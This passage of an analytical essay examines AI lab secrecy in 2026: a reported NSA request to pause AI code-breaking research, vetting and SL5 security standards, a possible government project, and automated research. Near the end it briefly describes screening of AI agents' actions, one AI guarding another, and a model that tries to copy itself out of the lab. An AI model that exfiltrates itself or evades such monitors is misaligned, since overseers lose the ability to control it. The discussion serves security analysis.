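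According to the same sources, the NSA was considering whether to require people in the AI industry to hold a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. It also wanted to see significant code-breaking findings first and to limit commercial users' use of AI to search for weaknesses. It had shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal rules, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them.

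VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the private conversations between the labs and the government took place in the summer. He reports that the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He says it was unclear whether every lab had agreed to pause.

On December 8 the NSA responded publicly that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to the Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency said it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies who were targeting their technology and staff. The quoted remarks deny the general charge but do not address whether the NSA had asked for a pause or proposed clearances. On the same day, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat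 to Speech* (2026) went further than the Reuters report and said the NSA had already directed the companies to adopt the restrictions.

| Claim | Who made it | On record? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses, told the government and withheld the methods | The two companies | Yes |
| The companies are restricting the use of their models to attack common encryption | The two companies | Yes |
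| The NSA asked for a pause, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic complied | Unnamed sources | No, and VandeHei is unsure that all complied |
| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look at findings | Two unnamed sources | No |
| The pause has cost Anthropic nearly two months | One unnamed source | No |
| The NSA is not slowing advances in technology | The NSA | Yes |

If the reports are right, the NSA obtained a pause that it had no obvious power to order. Restricted Data covers only nuclear information. The executive order on classification normally excludes what a company discovers with its own money, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies to inventions that someone seeks to patent. The government could use export controls to keep foreign staff away from unpublished findings, as it briefly did with Anthropic's models in June. An unpaid contract like the one with KMS Fusion might be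 simpler.

The companies had reasons to agree even without a law. They may have shared the agency's concern, and they need the government's goodwill. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and has kept this power largely hidden. A lab that expects officials to examine its next product has more to lose by refusing a request than Davida had.

### Whether the government should decide

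In a podcast broadcast on December 6, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to claim the power to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". Altman treats encryption as a special case, so his view does not imply that officials should control AI research in general.

A good argument for this position is that a lab cannot easily judge how much a weakness matters without knowing which military systems depend on the affected code, or what foreign agencies have already found. The NSA knows more about both. Some intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the labs' work, according to VandeHei, and the labs are responsible for their own security. A smaller group of cleared researchers would give a thief fewer people to approach.

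However, the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so a first look would give it a reason to delay repairs. It has reportedly done so before, using a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company, which left other Windows users exposed. Clearances did not keep the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. The next month, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in British hospitals and around the world. Microsoft had released a repair in March, but many users had not installed it.

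Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the restrictions would fail even if the NSA's motives were good, because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He also told Democracy Now! that the upgrade to newer encryption was overdue, but that the government should give people much clearer information about it.

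Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, takes a more moderate view. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordination between labs and security agencies, and care in disclosing attacks on systems in use. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself, which would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her point in their joint statement, perhaps the closest they came to criticizing the pause on record.

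Castro (2026) adds in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He is most concerned about academics. According to Democracy Now!, the proposals would cut them off from AI tools for encryption research, and academics are the most likely to examine the new standards in public.

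It is harder to assess how far the reported pause set Anthropic back. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. The pause did not necessarily use up two-thirds of that lead, because the 90 days describe AI models in general, while the pause applied to one subject and Anthropic continued to improve its models in the meantime. Anthropic also published findings on November 30, during the reported pause, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption, though it may have completed that work before the pause began.

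A clearance requirement would also divide the labs' staff by nationality. The companies employ foreign experts in many countries and would have to seek exemptions or restrict the work to Americans. One source told Reuters that the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

The clearance proposal would protect less than it seems to. A cryptographer who loses access to her notes still remembers the main idea, and she has a grievance and perhaps an offer from a lab abroad. Vannevar Bush overrode the Navy's objection to Arthur Compton to avoid this kind of risk, but the proposal, as the source describes it, would shut out people the labs hired for their knowledge.

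### How well the 2026 secret held

If VandeHei is right that the conversations began in the summer, a few companies and the government kept the matter from the public for several months. As far as outsiders know, the methods themselves have not leaked.

That is a success, but not a very demanding test. If 200 people knew the methods for six months, that would be 100 person-years. At the Los Alamos rate of one known spy for every 1,200 person-years, the chance that any of them was passing the secret to a foreign power would be only about 8 percent. If one was, the public would probably not have heard about it.

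The existence of the findings was harder to hide. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes several clues, including vague social media posts by employees and researchers who said they had seen results. Some of these clues may have concerned the lattice papers that Anthropic later published. During the Second World War, a Soviet physicist learned from the absence of American papers on fission, but cryptographers in 2026 also had hints about what was missing.

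The sources for the reports of the pause apparently objected to it or thought the public should know. The Reuters sources described frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers, and talked about the NSA's proposals rather than the mathematics. This fits the usual pattern of deliberate leaks, so the NSA could expect its restrictions to leak sooner than the secrets they protect.

Rediscovery is the larger problem. At least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, made discoveries of this kind independently, and VandeHei reports that Google, to a lesser extent, had also made unexpectedly fast progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, either company could have published them without the other's consent. If they found different ones, many more may remain to be found. Both possibilities suggest that finding such weaknesses depends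 more on a capable model than on any one person's insight, so another lab may find them when its models become good enough.

In one respect the government is in a stronger position than in 1981, when it had to persuade hundreds of authors, each of whom could work with pencil and paper. In 2026 it could reach much of the country's most advanced research in this area by asking three companies, because they own the models that do the work. Such models are a scarce ingredient, as uranium was for the centrifuge companies, but only until competitors catch up. A foreign lab 90 days behind could repeat a summer discovery by the end of the year. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own encryption until the first half of 2027, and organizations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably take longer.

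## Reducing the number of people who hold AI secrets

The NSA's reported proposals would confine AI research on code-breaking to a small cleared group. Labs and governments could treat other AI secrets the same way. The Manhattan Project hired hundreds of thousands of people but told perhaps a few thousand of them what they were making, and one government decided what those few thousand could see. An AI lab can also limit how many of its employees know a secret, but it has no authority over a rival that discovers the same thing.

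### What the labs can do themselves

The easiest step is to stop giving employees access to secrets they don't need. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, according to five people familiar with its practices cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

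The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. A lab that relied on such complexity to hide its secrets may therefore now have more potential leakers, even if it has hired no one new.

Restricting access to AI secrets takes engineers away from other work. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security. Will DePue, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

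Two months later, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The charges are unproven.

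If the allegations are true, stricter limits on access to code would not have stopped Alfozan, because he was after conversations. Separate meeting areas with their own access rules, which OpenAI now has, might have stopped him. Nationality controls probably would not have, because the deemed export rule does not treat permanent residents as foreign. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that Alfozan held a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade.

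The labs are also hiring people to watch for spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. If all 56 of Anthropic's recruits stayed, the company would have about one counterintelligence worker for every 95 employees. Constantin reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

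However, monitoring adds to the number of people who hold secrets. Someone who reviews what researchers search for, open and copy can learn a good deal about their work, and may see information from several compartments when the researchers cannot.

A lab can also hardly keep its biggest secrets from the executives who run it. In November 2026, Jensen Huang lost his job as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after he admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials believe China's security ministry had recruited. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think the company lost secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an executive may already be too emotionally invested to listen by the time a security officer raises concerns.

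### Vetting by level of access

A lab can vet employees according to their access. Just Security recommends three levels of vetting within the kind of technology control plan that defense contractors use. For most employees, the lab would check only immigration status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for weapons knowledge, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

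The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from frontier labs. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that RAND published in 2024. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker they are planning for as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. They want labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

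Their preliminary draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels.

| Level | Checks | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and periodic criminal-record checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form and closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and references | Also giving notice of travel and needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
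| 5 | The same interviews and intensive monitoring | Also special rules for people who guard weights, and restrictions after leaving |

Only people at level 5 could enter the most protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. An insider would therefore need an accomplice or a careless colleague to steal the weights. If each of two guards independently had a 1 percent chance of being willing to steal them, the chance that both were willing would be 1 in 10,000. That chance would be much higher if the guards were friends who had been recruited together.

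The draft also uses physical limits that don't depend on trusting anyone. Model weights would be kept in enclaves with a cap on how fast data can leave. The task force has not settled the cap, but at 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take almost four months to copy out. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines would take about twenty seconds, so other barriers would have to protect it. The cap also would not stop the researcher with the pathogen result from memorizing it and leaving.

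Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". Their disclosure form imitates the government's clearance questionnaire, but a company can check the answers only against sources it can lawfully use, which don't include intelligence files. Someone who lies on a company's form usually risks only the job, whereas lying on the government's form is a federal crime. A lab's own security chief would certify its buildings, and the task force has not decided how to screen people who are not American citizens.

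Even a good check for spies will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is a spy, and a check catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about fifty loyal employees and still miss the spy one time in five. A lab could interview all fifty and clear most of them. If it dismissed them instead, fifty people who know its secrets would look for work at its competitors.

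### The California law and the June 2026 memorandum

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits secret background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose in writing what the investigation covers, get the person's written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report.

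These rules are sensible for warehouse job applicants but awkward when a firm is trying to find out whether an engineer works for a foreign intelligence service, because a spy could learn from the report what the investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". The law still allows vetting, and a lab can ask its own questions and monitor its own systems, subject to other privacy laws.

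A government could help by keeping the sensitive part of the investigation to itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, offers a way to do this. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence officials until October 3 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats, and improving the physical security of data centers.

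The memorandum doesn't require companies to accept this help or create a new penalty for researchers who leak. On December 8 the NSA said it was "collaborating with the labs" against foreign spies, according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). That fits the plan, but the statement did not mention vetting.

Just Security suggests that officials could examine an employee's background and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This would keep the file from a spy, but it would also give an innocent employee little to argue against. When the Department of Energy suspends a weapons scientist's clearance, the scientist gets a letter explaining why and can request a hearing. An AI employee might learn only that they had lost access to the models they worked on, and the proposal does not mention an appeal. Congress could require one, or could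 override the California rules only for a short list of sensitive jobs.

Vetting based on conduct would benefit foreign employees most, since they may otherwise be excluded. According to Just Security, officials considered barring all foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. The State Department's rules for weapons technology offer a partial model. They permit some transfers after an employer has screened foreign staff for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there. But they also set a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese nationals, so a lab would probably have to keep its Chinese staff away from tests designed to draw out weapons information.

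Full government clearances would be much harder to arrange. LawAI found that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence programs can take six months to more than a year. Only citizens are eligible. Past drug use may also disqualify people or discourage them from applying, which LawAI thinks matters more in Silicon Valley than elsewhere. At a lab growing as fast as Anthropic, a large part of the staff might be waiting for clearance at any time.

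### A government project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people in every kind of mental work. It wanted the government to offer long-term contracts to leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Most of the researchers would presumably have remained employees of private companies, as DuPont's workers did at Hanford.

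No such project has followed. The government has instead moved toward helping private labs protect themselves. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, described a provision in the 2025 intelligence authorization legislation for an "AI Security Playbook" that would cover model weights, insider threats and clearances. NSPM-11 ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on. It also directed the Department of Energy to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, the department's program for applying AI to science. None of these steps puts a lab's research under government control.

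A proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, falls between the two approaches. It calls for a national effort to develop Security Level 5 protections, including personnel security, that both the government and private companies could use. A lab that adopted them would still own its models and decide what to publish.

The best argument for a government project is that no other measure would change who may publish. Vetting and restricted rooms can reduce the number of people at each lab who know a secret, but if five labs make the same discovery, each is still free to release it. When the harm is hard to judge, a mistaken release is much more likely if five labs decide separately than if one party decides for all. A government can also check applicants against its own intelligence and make unauthorized disclosure a crime even when no one profits from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner,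 a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no startup could protect such powerful systems against a determined state.

The first obstacle is that researchers could decline to join a government project. Bomb designers could lawfully work only for the government, but AI researchers could move to a foreign lab. Many of those who stayed could not get a security clearance. Anyone who became a federal employee might also have to sell company shares under conflict of interest rules, which LawAI identifies as a steep barrier even for short periods of government service. Using contractors would avoid some of these problems, as it did in the 1940s.

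A merged project would also put several labs' secrets within reach of the same spies. Today a spy in one lab can learn that lab's secrets. At Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs could learn about the whole bomb because its designers worked in one place and talked freely. Restricting researchers to the information they need would reduce the danger, but it would also remove much of the benefit of bringing them together.

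Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different objection in 2025, warning that China would see such a project as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. The Manhattan Project's main enemy did not know how far the work had got. An AI project on the same scale would be harder to hide because it would need enormous data centers, and China would already know about the plan from a public report to Congress.

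Government-secured labs seem better than a government-run one, at least while foreign labs are only months behind. A merger would give the U.S. government control over what American companies publish, but a foreign lab could publish or sell the same discovery soon afterward. Protecting weights from theft is worthwhile even if the protection lasts only a few months, and it doesn't require anyone to change employers.

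### Whether automation leaves fewer people to trust

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Soni (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

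If AI agents do the experiments, fewer people may need to know how an experiment works. Suppose 200 people now have to know a training method and automation reduces the number to 20. At the Los Alamos rate of one known spy for every 1,200 person-years, the chance of at least one spy among them over five years would fall from 57 percent to 8 percent. A lab could also investigate 20 people far more thoroughly than 200.

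Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes a scenario in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 to 100,000. Such a company could have fewer employees than the wartime Los Alamos laboratory.

So far automation has not reduced the number of people who hold AI secrets. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, while Claude took over more and more of the work. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to a summary by Globaia, most of the speedup came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. The researchers who work on those parts still need to understand the methods.

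Agents also leave code and logs that a thief could copy, and they can answer questions about their work. Anyone who can question an agent may become a holder of a secret, though the agent itself is not a holder in the way a person or organization is. If a lab gives its agents access to every project to make them more useful, an employee cleared for one project might learn about the others by asking an agent. Alfozan allegedly used an internal AI tool in a similar way to learn about executives' plans.

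A lab could give each AI agent only the files its task requires, just as Groves limited what each worker knew. Software follows such limits more reliably than the scientists who got around them by visiting Leo Szilard's office, but the agents could not notice when one team had already solved another's problem.

Someone also has to watch the agents. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Many were probably harmless mistakes. People who reviewed even a fraction of them would see a good deal of secret research. Automated screening would need fewer people, but the lab would then rely on one AI system to guard against another. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat, although their first draft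 has no measures specifically for it.

Finally, automation helps outsiders make the same discoveries. A rival with a capable model could repeat in weeks what once took a large team years, without recruiting anyone who knew the secret. Small companies could also do frontier research more easily if they could get enough computing power. If fifty companies of 100 people replaced one lab of 5,000, the number of employees would stay the same, but fifty companies would be free to publish instead of one. Automation therefore seems likely to reduce leaks from any one lab while making rediscovery faster, and the second effect may well be larger for methods that need little computing power to find.

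### What smaller circles would cost

Few people need to copy model weights, so a lab can restrict that ability without losing much. Restricting knowledge of a training method does more harm, because researchers improve the method by debating it. Compartmentalization kept Manhattan Project scientists from learning promptly about the Navy's enrichment work, and an AI lab could make the same kind of mistake. The strictest rules in the SL5 draft would forbid interactive coding inside the weight enclaves and require every program to be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. The task force allows faster experiments elsewhere on the protected network, but it admits that its limits might make training across several distant sites infeasible.

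Stricter access rules would particularly disadvantage foreign researchers. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team proposed in April 2026 that foreign hires get a faster route to citizenship, which would let more of them qualify for clearances. Excluding them could also harm security. In 1950 the American government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because it suspected him of being a Communist. It kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. The government had taken away his best reason to stay, though he might have gone home anyway.

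Sharing AI secrets with fewer people would also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic's argument in a February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR's later estimate of a doubled pace suggests that this was a serious omission. METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. It could do this because the companies gave it access, and each visit added a few people who knew their secrets.

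A lab can keep this kind of review by vetting a few evaluators and letting them publish their conclusions. Government involvement might make publication harder. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process in August that could influence how companies develop advanced AI. Many of its details remain confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the rules are working.

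Letting fewer people know a secret makes leaks less likely, but it also makes whistleblowing less likely. If each person who knows about a dangerous shortcut has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 98 percent with 200 people and 33 percent with 20. The chance may be even lower if the 20 are the people who took the shortcut.

Legal protection only partly solves this problem. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, predicts that regulators will treat retaliation by AI developers as a serious obstruction of the state's law. But that law can protect only people who know about the danger. If the federal government classified the evidence, an employee could not lawfully take it to the state attorney general unless someone there had the right clearance and a need to know. A classified project would need its own inspector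 general, with access to every compartment and the freedom to report to Congress.

The most serious drawback of a small circle may be the power it would give to whoever controls it. The government already has considerable influence over private labs. After the June order against Anthropic, Fortune (2026) observed that investors had to consider the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product overnight. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

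A company can refuse a use it considers wrong, lose the contract, and stay in business, and its employees can quit for a lab with other policies. In a single government project, anyone who left after refusing would lose access to the field's best models, and if AI agents did most of the work, the departure might barely affect the project. An unlawful order that needs 5,000 people to carry it out can fail because a few hundred refuse or one of them leaks it. The same order could succeed without anyone outside learning of it if it needed only 20 people and a large number of obedient agents.
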